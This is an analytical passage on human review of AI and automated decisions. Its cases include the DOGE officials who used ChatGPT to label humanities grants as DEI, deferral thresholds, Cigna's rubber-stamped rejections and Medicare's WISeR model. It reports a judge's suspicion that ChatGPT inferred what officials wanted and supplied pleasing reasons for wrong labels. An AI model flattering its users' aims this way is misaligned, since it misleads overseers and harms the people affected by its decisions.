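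GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes than the other two models, but its mistakes were more closely tied to particular topics. An operator that looks only at the overall error rate could therefore adopt a more accurate model without noticing that its remaining errors fall mostly on one topic, such as political arguments.

The models' explanations did not help much. When the researchers asked why "Can you read?" was toxic, a GPT model replied that the writer probably meant to belittle someone, an explanation that would fit almost any rude remark. The question was leading, because it told the model that the comment was toxic. But the reply is also a warning to reviewers that a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong verdict.

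Results also vary between models. The four models that applied Bluesky's rules to the same posts, for example, differed widely in how many of their flags were correct. An operator that switches models may therefore change what its users can say, even if its rules stay the same.

Wang and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o, the best-known model Davidson tested, is also from that period. Developers have since released several generations of better models, so these error rates should not be applied to the models of late 2026. Larger models did better in both studies, which suggests that current models read text more accurately. Meta's tests, in which its models made fewer mistakes than people, also suggest this.

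### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for books, archives, exhibitions and teaching. Outside experts, staff and an advisory council normally consider an application before the chair decides. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the ruling in a case brought by scholars and writers, reconstructs what happened next from emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

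NEH staff first rated the grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection with DEI and some related subjects. On 12 March, agency leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "gay", much as the Pentagon had searched its images, and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

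Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "N/A". He pasted the short description of each grant into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications.

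ChatGPT answered yes to all of the following.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Restoring the oldest building in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
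| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | It recognises the veterans' contributions |

ChatGPT was wrong to classify the Roman laws, the Dutch house and the concert tapes as DEI, because people would not ordinarily describe them that way. A definition of DEI might have prevented the mistake. Its answers about the massacre and the Chinese American veterans are easier to understand, because the words "at all" make yes a plausible answer for anything that concerns a minority. It answered no for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss books about war.

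McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what the officials wanted and supplied reasons to please them. This is possible, but the question was so vague that it could have produced many of the same answers anyway. A simple check would have been to ask it again with a definition, and then with the opposite slant.

The officials made the most important choices. They decided that a connection with DEI was a reason to cancel a grant, wrote the question for ChatGPT, and gave it only a summary to read. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. By McMahon's count, the government cancelled 1,057 grants because the process had marked them as DEI. It also cancelled roughly 400 others without that label, because the previous administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so a project had little protection even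 if ChatGPT answered that it was unrelated to DEI.

One person with relevant experience, the agency's acting chair Michael McDonald, did object. He received a spreadsheet containing ChatGPT's reasons without being told where they came from. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any project whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but he acknowledged that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and the next day Fox sent out most of the cancellations under McDonald's name.

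ChatGPT's reasons were useful because they let someone who knew the field see that some labels were wrong. When lawyers later showed McDonald examples, he agreed that several made no sense. But he had no power to act on what he saw. The recipients had even less information, because the standard letter cited the president's agenda and the agency's priorities without explaining what was wrong with their projects.

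### The government's defence

The government argued in court that any classification of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as only an "intermediary step". The government also argued that McDonald had made the final decision, that it does not have to fund every kind of speech, and that a new administration may cut waste and set its own priorities.

McMahon agreed that an administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But she found that this one had cancelled existing grants because of the views it thought they expressed, and had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which ones to cancel. She also found that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and noted that the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's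 reason.

On 7 May 2026 she ruled the cancellations unlawful and ordered the government to withdraw the notices. Her order does not require the government to pay the money immediately, and because it is a trial court's ruling, it does not bind other courts.

Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm commentary, interprets the case as one of too little human involvement at each stage. That is only partly right, because Fox and Cavanaugh could have changed the outcome for any grant. A careful check might have saved the grant for the Roman laws, but probably not the one for the documentary about the massacre. Fox said under oath that he agreed with ChatGPT about the documentary because it was "focused on a singular race".

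More accurate software would not have solved the legal problem either. In McMahon's view, the government may not cancel a grant over its viewpoint, so it did not matter whether the labels were correct. A better model would not have flagged the Dutch house, but it would still have helped officials find the projects they had no right to cancel.

### What a model can and cannot replace

Online communities also have to decide what their rules should be, and Neumann and colleagues argue that a policy in a prompt can't do this for them. When volunteer moderators discuss a borderline post, they work out what a rule means and notice when the community's norms have changed. If a model decides instead, the moderators lose some of that knowledge. They may start to word their rules to suit the model, or keep the prompt secret to prevent evasion, which makes it harder for members to know or challenge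 the rules. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions.

Neumann and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and parts of it go too far. They write that AI can only look backward, because it learned from past language. But a forum can give a model this week's rule and the whole conversation, publish the prompt, and let members debate the model's mistakes. The stronger point is that somebody has to hold that debate and have the authority to change the rule afterwards. A model can summarise both sides or suggest new wording, but the members have to live with the result.

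Better reading does not help when the record lacks the deciding fact, though that fact is sometimes easy to get. NEH already had the full applications, and a model could have read them much faster than Fox and Cavanaugh. A model could also write to the benefit claimant whose flat burned down, ask him what happened, and read the fire report he sends back. How much it can find out depends on which records it may open and whom it may contact. If it can't reach the housing officer who saw the fire, it has little way of knowing whether the report is genuine.

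A model can generate an explanation for a decision, but nobody can sue it, dismiss it or question it under oath. McMahon established what had happened to the grants partly because the scholars' lawyers could question Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald. She could also read the prompts and answers, which Fox had kept in spreadsheets. A written prompt, if the agency discloses it, is easier to examine than an official's private opinion. The government at first gave the court only 27 documents, none of which showed that it had used AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

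Putting an official's name on the decision is not enough either. The cancellation letters carried McDonald's name and told grantees to contact him with urgent questions, but he had not written them and could not have stopped them.

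## Which cases should go to a person?

In the spring of 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is about four million posts a month for each reviewer, so software has to choose which ones a person will see.

### Comparing three costs

The standard rule for this choice comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can leave a smudged letter unread instead of guessing. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, unread letters and correct readings, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for when to leave a letter unread.

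Suppose a post has a probability *p* of breaking a platform's rules. If the software blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrongful block. If the software allows it, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. A reviewer who never errs costs only the time the review takes. The platform should therefore

- block automatically if (1 − *p*) × the cost of a wrongful block is below the cost of review,
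- allow automatically if *p* × the cost of a miss is below the cost of review, and
- send everything else to a person.

If a wrongful block counts as a loss of 200, a missed violation as 50 and a human review as 5, the software should block posts with more than a 97.5 percent chance of breaking the rules, allow those with less than a 10 percent chance and send the rest to a person.

| Probability of a violation | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Best choice |
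|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 190 | 5 | Allow |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 5 | Review |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 5 | Review |
| 95% | 47.5 | 10 | 5 | Review |
| 99% | 49.5 | 2 | 5 | Block |

Review is most valuable at 80 percent, where even the better automatic choice has an expected loss of 40. It would be most valuable at 50 percent only if both mistakes caused the same loss.

The answer also depends on whose losses the operator counts. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, set the cost of a moderation mistake at the business a company would lose when customers left over it. A benefit agency that did the same might count a wrongful refusal as 20, its own cost of handling the complaint, instead of 200. It would then refuse people automatically at 75 percent.

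### When the reviewer or the score is wrong

Real reviewers make mistakes, which makes review less worthwhile. Suppose they wrongly block 10 percent of the harmless posts they see and wrongly allow 10 percent of the violations. A review then costs 5 + 0.1 × [200(1 − *p*) + 50*p*], and the software should defer only posts with between about a 38 and 95 percent chance of being a violation. Most of the change is at the lower end. A post with a 20 percent chance is now better allowed without review, because a reviewer might wrongly block it. If reviewers got 44 percent of both kinds of post wrong, no post would be worth sending to them.

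The rule also assumes that the software's scores are calibrated, meaning that 90 percent of the posts it scores at 90 percent are violations. If it scores a group of posts at 98 percent but only 90 percent of them are violations, it will block them all automatically, at an average cost of 20 each, whereas a perfect reviewer would have cost 5 each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case.

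Small errors often do no harm, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the software only has to determine which side of a threshold a case falls on. With the costs above, a post is handled the same way whether its true probability is 98 or 99 percent.

### More cases than reviewers can read

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case and six hours a day on reviews can finish 72 cases a day, so ten reviewers can finish 720. At its lower threshold, the imaginary platform's filter flagged 24,650 of a million posts. Ten reviewers would need about 34 working days to clear them. If a million new posts arrived every day, the platform would need 343 reviewers to keep up.

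Deferring a case to a person can do as much harm as a wrong decision if the wait is long. If the platform hides a concert announcement while it waits for review and restores it after the concert, the user is harmed as much as by a wrongful block, and the platform has also paid for the review. If the platform leaves flagged posts up until someone reviews them, a threat may frighten its target for a month.

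A platform can assign a higher cost to each review when reviewers are busy, since each new case delays the others. Raising the cost from 5 to 20 narrows the band for deferral to between 40 and 90 percent, and raising it to 30 narrows the band to between 60 and 85 percent. The platform can keep raising the cost until the queue is short enough. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that, in their model of this problem, the best threshold depends on how many cases are already waiting.

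Lykouris and Weng suggest a similar rule for moderation. The software estimates the harm it would do by deciding on a post itself, and compares this with the delay that sending the post to a reviewer would cause, based on how many similar posts are in the queue. They also criticise the common practice of sending reviewers whatever scores near the middle. Some kinds of borderline post are much alike, so a reviewer learns little from reading one. Another kind might be harmless on average but occasionally contain a serious threat, and reviewing those posts may be a better use of time. In simulations, their rule did better than rules that ignored the queue, but they did not try it on a real platform.

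A moving threshold is efficient, but it treats identical cases differently. The same joke might reach a moderator on a quiet morning and be removed automatically on a busy evening. That may be tolerable for comments under a video, but it is much harder to defend for benefit claims, where an agency can instead hire more reviewers or keep paying people while they wait.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule takes into account the software's confidence, but not whether the reviewer would do better on that case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, a method that takes both into account. In their example, a program is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide despite its low confidence.

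To train such a system, developers need past cases with both the correct answer and the reviewer's decision. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) adds "ask a person" to the answers the program can give. Training rewards that answer when the reviewer was right. If all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal program defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as it is. The program can also focus on learning the cases that people find hard, since reviewers will handle the others.

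Madras and colleagues tested their version on predictions of reoffending, using a simulated reviewer. The reviewer had a fact the software lacked, but the researchers reversed 30 percent of its decisions about younger defendants. The system learned to send it fewer of those cases. The best combinations of software and reviewer were more accurate than either alone, even though the reviewer was less accurate than the software overall.

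*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) also found a benefit in a test with real people, using a simple confidence threshold instead of a trained system. An AI model and members of the public checked 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. The researchers ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between its answers as a measure of its confidence.

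| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sentences with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| People alone | 80.6% correct | 71.3% correct |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% correct | 71.3% correct |

People improved the result by checking only 15 percent of the sentences, even though they were less accurate overall. The gain may be smaller in practice because the researchers picked one of the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences. The human answers were also majority votes, usually among several people, whereas most agencies would assign a single reviewer.

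Bachar and colleagues trained a second program to predict when a language model had made a moderation mistake. The program used the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers, the model's stated confidence, and whether its output had marked the evidence or the rule as unclear. When GPT-4o mini moderated English text, using a simple confidence threshold to send cases to people cost at least $132, compared with $127 for never using human review. The second program reduced the cost to $38 and sent people 148 cases instead of 331. On videos, it did no better than the best simple threshold for three of the nine models. These costs assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

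That study also separated two reasons for doubt, unclear evidence and unclear rules. A senior reviewer may be able to resolve a case with unclear evidence, but when the rule is unclear, the same question will keep coming back until somebody rewrites the rule. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help, because it made them more confident without making their confidence more reliable.

A reviewer's accuracy can also vary during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy scans in the early morning but only 72 percent in the late morning. Their system tracks a reviewer's recent accuracy and sends fewer cases to someone who is getting tired. In a test on hate speech with a simulated reviewer, it raised overall accuracy from 90.7 to 92.1 percent. They warn that managers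 could use the same records to monitor workers. Also, if the system stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when she has recovered.

Many agencies will not have enough data to train a system to choose which cases go to a person. In an image-labelling test, *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) estimated that one trained system needed at least 11,000 human labels before it reliably beat a simpler method that used 1,500. A benefit office would also need the correct answer for each past case, which it usually lacks.

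It may be a mistake to choose between the person and the software when each has information the other lacks. Suppose a benefit may go into someone else's bank account only if that person is the claimant's carer. The software can identify the account's owner, but only the caseworker knows who the carer is, so neither can decide alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case like this, in which choosing one or the other gives the right answer only half the time and combining their information does better. It may therefore be enough to ask the caseworker one question instead of handing over the whole decision.

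### Mistakes the software is sure about

All these methods rely on the software, or a second program, to identify doubtful cases, so mistakes made with high confidence never reach a reviewer. Saketos and colleagues point out that if a system overestimates its accuracy on some kind of case, it stops sending those cases to people and so never receives the answers that would correct it.

The best remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the cases that the software decided by itself, whatever their scores. One reviewer can check 59 automatic blocks in only about five hours. If 5 percent of all automatic blocks were wrong, a random sample of that size would have less than a 5 percent chance of containing no mistakes. A platform that finds all 59 correct can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of its automatic blocks are wrong.

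Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use this kind of test to decide how much work to give AI. In their example, one program answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Before launch, experts check answers that the system would release at different thresholds. The method then picks the threshold that automates the most work while the evidence still shows an error rate below 5 percent.

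When experts had checked few answers, the method let the AI handle only 2.5 percent of the questions. As they checked more, the share rose to 24 percent, and only about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong. Rules that relied only on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5 percent limit or automated at most 1.3 percent of the questions. The guarantee depends on the questions and the software staying the same, so an organisation would need to keep sampling after launch.

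Finding missed violations takes far more work because they are rare. The imaginary filter missed 250 violations among 975,350 unflagged posts, or one in about 3,900. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The ten reviewers would have to read about 39,000 posts to find ten violations, which would take them 54 working days. The platform can find more by concentrating on posts that users have reported or that scored just below the threshold. But it still needs some random checks, because a missed violation may have a very low score and no user reports.

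Sampling also takes reviewers away from the queue. Lykouris and Weng limit this by setting aside some review time for posts that would teach the software most, with no more than one such post waiting at a time. DWP's control group for Universal Credit advances similarly lets staff check requests that the model did not flag.

### Unequal deferral

Sending doubtful cases to people can widen the gap between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that software is often less certain about groups that appear rarely in its training data, so members of those groups may have to wait for a reviewer more often. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting software skip the cases it is unsure about generally raises its average accuracy, but can also widen the gap in accuracy between groups, which the higher average can hide.

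Combining a classifier with a human reviewer can increase bias even if the reviewer is fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested a hate speech classifier whose rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African American English than for other tweets. Their simulated reviewer was equally accurate on both groups, with a gap of only 3 points. When the researchers combined the two by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 45 points.

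For example, suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless tweets in the dialect and 20 percent of the others. If its confidence is high for the first group and low for the second, reviewers will correct mistakes mainly in the second. They might reduce the second group's error rate to 5 percent while the first group's stays at 30, which would widen the gap from 10 points to 25. An operator therefore has to compare the groups on final decisions, because testing the classifier and the reviewers separately would miss the problem.

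Madras and colleagues add a penalty for unequal errors when they train the whole system. When the simulated reviewer was heavily biased, their system learned to defer to it at different rates for the two groups, which counteracted some of the bias. An agency that did this would give people different access to a human reviewer because of their race or age, and would have to justify that to the people who got less.

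### Decisions that always go to a person

Some decisions are too serious to leave to a software score. If wrongly stopping a family's income is set at 20,000 on the scale used above, a benefit agency should stop it automatically only when the software is more than 99.975 percent sure. No agency could check its scores that precisely, because it would have to detect one mistake in 4,000 cases. It is simpler to require a person for every such decision.

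Binns argues that people are owed a decision on the merits of their own case, which is a reason for human review that does not depend on cost. If so, a high score does not remove the duty to consider what they have to say. A cost rule could include a very large penalty for ignoring them, but setting that penalty would be the same moral judgement in a less obvious form.

Organisations can also decide in advance which kinds of case to leave to software. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) tested a version of this for moderation, to automate many decisions without asking a person about each one. Managers can explain such a rule to the public more easily than a threshold of 97.5 percent.

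These rules work best when they are based on what the software is about to do. A platform can reliably send every account closure to a person because its software can always detect when it is about to close an account. A rule that sends all satire to moderators is less reliable because it will miss any satire that the software misclassifies as literal.

Mandatory review also takes up reviewers' time. If the ten reviewers had to approve 3,000 account closures a day, they would have about 72 seconds for each and no time for other work. The platform would have to hire more people, close fewer accounts or let some closures wait.

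## What makes a review more than a formality?

In two months of 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records seen by the news organisation ProPublica. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the rejections, but former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files.

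Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for that diagnosis. Doctors then approved the rejections in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to approve 50. Cigna denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

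One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. This doctor had the record and the time to read it, and did not work for the company that would have to pay.

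Cigna had a financial reason not to read the files. Former executives said that an ordinary rejection could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to its list, and estimated that this would reject about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than a proper review would have cost, so adding the test would save money only if doctors signed the rejections without doing that review.

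### What a reviewer needs

Besides time, a reviewer needs information that the software did not use, as staff in Allegheny County had. Cigna's doctors had only the result of a comparison between two codes, so even ten minutes with it would not have helped them much.

Reviewers also need to know the rule and how to apply it. When HMRC had only temporary staff for its Child Benefit checks, it decided that they could not judge the payroll evidence. Reviewers need the authority to change the outcome, too. The acting head of the humanities agency saw that some of ChatGPT's reasons made no sense, but he lacked that authority.

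Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong, as the experiments on predicting reoffending suggested. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard, but it showed how quickly they had cleared their cases, which gave doctors who wanted a better score a reason to read less.

Reviewers who start out careful may not stay careful. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people relied more on software over time if it simply gave them answers. When it later gave wrong answers, they missed even obvious mistakes. The article does not give the size of the effect, but the finding is a reason to keep testing reviewers long after their training.

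### One override in a hundred

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. The software used 24 facts about each person, including age, gender, disability and interview answers. About 30 percent went into the third group, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice the centres offered them little. Clerks could reject the software's choice, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions.

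Most of these clerks didn't have time to consider the cases in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Accepting the software's choice was safer, because a clerk who changed it would have to defend the change.

A low override rate is often taken as a sign of rubber-stamping, but good software needs few overrides. If *e* is the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of right recommendations that they change by mistake, then:

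override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*

Very different reviewers can therefore have the same override rate.

| | Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewers | 20% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Poor software, random overrides | 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

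To tell these apart, someone has to independently measure how often the software is wrong. When a filter looks for something rare, a large share of its flags are usually wrong. At its lower threshold, the imaginary platform's filter had a precision of 19 percent, so careful moderators should clear about 81 percent of the posts it flags. If they cleared only 1 percent, they would be approving thousands of wrongful removals.

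Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the Polish software failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. The fact that clerks rarely overrode it is therefore not evidence that it worked well.

But the clerks may have resisted the software more than the statistics suggest. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that some worked around it without openly correcting it. Clerks had to choose one of 22 options to record what each person described as the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who knew how the scoring worked could have picked an option that led to the group she preferred, and this would have appeared in the statistics as agreement. An agency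 that punishes overrides may therefore get false data as well as bad decisions.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a program called Omnilert to search their camera images for guns. Since 2023 it has sent staff thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. On 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a pupil at Kenwood High School who was holding a packet of crisps. Reviewers quickly recognised the mistake, but police officers still came and drew their guns on him.

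According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 pm, and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal, who had also received the alert, reported it to the school's police officer. The officer called the local station because it was after school hours, and police arrived at 7:23.

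The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. A state inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reports. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

Under the school system's procedure, only the safety staff were supposed to decide whether to call the police. Fifteen people received the alert, and most of them, including the principal, were meant to get it for information only. The school system told investigators that it had trained principals before switching the software on, but it had no attendance records to prove it.

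These reviewers had enough time and information, and they made the right decision. But the alert had already gone to people who could act on it, so the reviewers could only try to retract it. The school system could instead hold each alert until the safety staff confirm it. That would have delayed this one by about two minutes, which is acceptable for a false alarm but could be serious if a pupil really had a gun. The inspector general recommended that the schools reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year.

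The inspector general also found that the software had shown no bias, because it looks at objects and does not consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, a question that can't be settled by a finding about the software.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the US public health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, has traditionally let doctors provide most treatments without prior approval. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states. Under this model, private companies use AI to check requests for 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections in the spine. Doctors may still treat a patient without requesting approval,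 but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), software alone may not refuse a Medicare request on medical grounds. A clinician must first conduct a medical review and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's rules. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two in urgent cases. A doctor who disagrees can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who specialises in the condition.

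CMS pays the companies for refusals but not for approvals. For each refused request that qualifies, the formula is:

payment = 25% × *B* × (1 − *d*) × *q*

*B* is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area, and *d* is the share of claims for it that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier, *q*, is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on measures such as accuracy and speed. If a procedure costs Medicare $2,000 and *d* is 10 percent, a company earns $450 for refusing it when *q* is 100 percent and $405 when *q* is 90 percent.

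CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that other rules discourage wrongful refusals. A company loses its payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal, and it pays for every further review. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company that performs badly. These are real safeguards, but the first two work only if somebody challenges the refusal. Medicare's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the programme. In the example above, the company loses up to $450 if a clinician overrules the software and approves the procedure.

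EFF sued for CMS's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. In the first three months, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS made Virtix submit an improvement plan, but the law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that CMS's findings concerned late decisions, not the accuracy of the AI. Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

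A high refusal rate does not prove that clinicians were rubber-stamping the software's decisions, because CMS chose services it thought doctors overused. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country over the programme's first six months and found that steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other services by 19.5 percent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

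Some patients waited a long time for care that the companies eventually approved. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington State with severe back pain, was refused a steroid injection after three weeks, then approved for it four weeks later, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In June 2026 Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for each state's waiting times, approvals, refusals and appeals. To show whether the clinicians' reviews are genuine, CMS would also need to publish how often they reject the software's advice, how long they spend on each refusal, and how many refusals its auditors find wrong.

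### Procedures that make reviewers think

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's can reduce automation bias. This protects them from bad advice, but it may also lead them to ignore good advice. Caseworkers in Douglas County, who saw the software's score only after discussing a report, rarely changed their minds.

It is harder to review a fraud flag without being influenced by it because, unless the agency mixes in other cases, as DWP does, the reviewer knows that the software picked every case in the queue.

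An agency can also require reviewers to give reasons. It should require them for agreeing with the system as well as for overriding it, because otherwise agreeing is less work. At one minute each, writing reasons for Cigna's 300,000 rejections would have taken 5,000 hours, instead of the 100 hours the rejections took. Reviewers in a hurry may paste in a stock phrase such as "not medically necessary", so the agency would do better to make them name the document that settled the case.

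Explaining the software's recommendation to reviewers helps only sometimes. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance under particular conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. "No wages since March" is easy to check if the reviewer can open the payroll record, but a list of 40 weighted factors probably isn't. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews research which found that explanations can also speed up moderators' work, though this does not necessarily improve their decisions.

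An agency can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which an override rate doesn't show, by adding test cases with known answers to the queue and giving some of them a wrong recommendation. A reviewer who receives two wrong recommendations a day will see about 40 in a month, enough to distinguish someone who catches nearly all of them from someone who misses half. She can also learn from her mistakes without harming a real claimant. The fault in Allegheny County's software was an accidental test of this kind. Planted cases have to look like ordinary ones, or reviewers will be careful only with the tests.

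A second reader can catch what the first misses, unless they just defer to the first. Suppose each reader misses 20 percent of wrongful refusals. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 percent, but if the second always follows the first, they will still miss 20 percent after twice the work. Meta's rule requiring a second reviewer did not keep the Colombian police cartoon out of its image bank, and Cigna's second doctor repeated the first one's mistake. Van Terheyden won only when his case went to someone outside the company. Group discussion might also help, but the Colorado trial could not measure its effect.

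### Protecting moderators

Content moderators often have only seconds for each post, and the posts can harm them. Park and colleagues cite studies linking the work to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The strain also drives moderators to quit, so platforms lose people who know the rules well. Platforms still depend on human moderators for difficult cases. In 2024, X (formerly Twitter) reported that human moderators had handled 99.75 percent of the more than two million hate speech posts it removed.

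Protective tools for image moderation have shown encouraging results. In one study that Park and colleagues describe, blurring images or turning them grey improved moderators' mood without making them less accurate. In another, letting moderators uncover parts of a blurred image as needed reduced their distress further. Results for breaks with pleasant pictures are more mixed. Videos of scenery and baby animals helped people labelling footage of car accidents, but similar images did not help people moderating racist, sexist and threatening text.

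Text is harder to soften because the harm comes from its meaning. Park and colleagues built HateBuffer, a tool that covers the name of the group a comment attacks and uses a language model to reword the insults. The full version lets moderators click to see the original words. The researchers divided 80 people into four groups and asked them to moderate comments on an imaginary news site. One group saw the original comments.

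All four groups judged between 75 and 80 percent of the comments correctly. Those who saw reworded insults caught slightly more of the hate speech, and also found the comments less hateful. But the people using the tool were no less tired or upset afterwards than those who saw the originals, even though they said in interviews that it gave them time to prepare. With only 80 people in four groups, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, and a short exercise can't show what the tool would do over months of daily work.

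Covering the name of a group also hides context that moderators often need, such as whether the writer is attacking another group or joking about their own. Moderators can uncover the name with a click, but someone with ten seconds for each post may not have time. A platform that adopted such a tool would probably also have to give its moderators more time for each post.

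## What does the law require of human review, and is it enough?

Until 1970, New York City could end a family's welfare payments before anyone in the family had spoken to the official who made the final decision. The family could discuss the problem with a caseworker and write to a senior official, but the city held a hearing only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional because an eligible family might have nothing to live on while it waited for a hearing.

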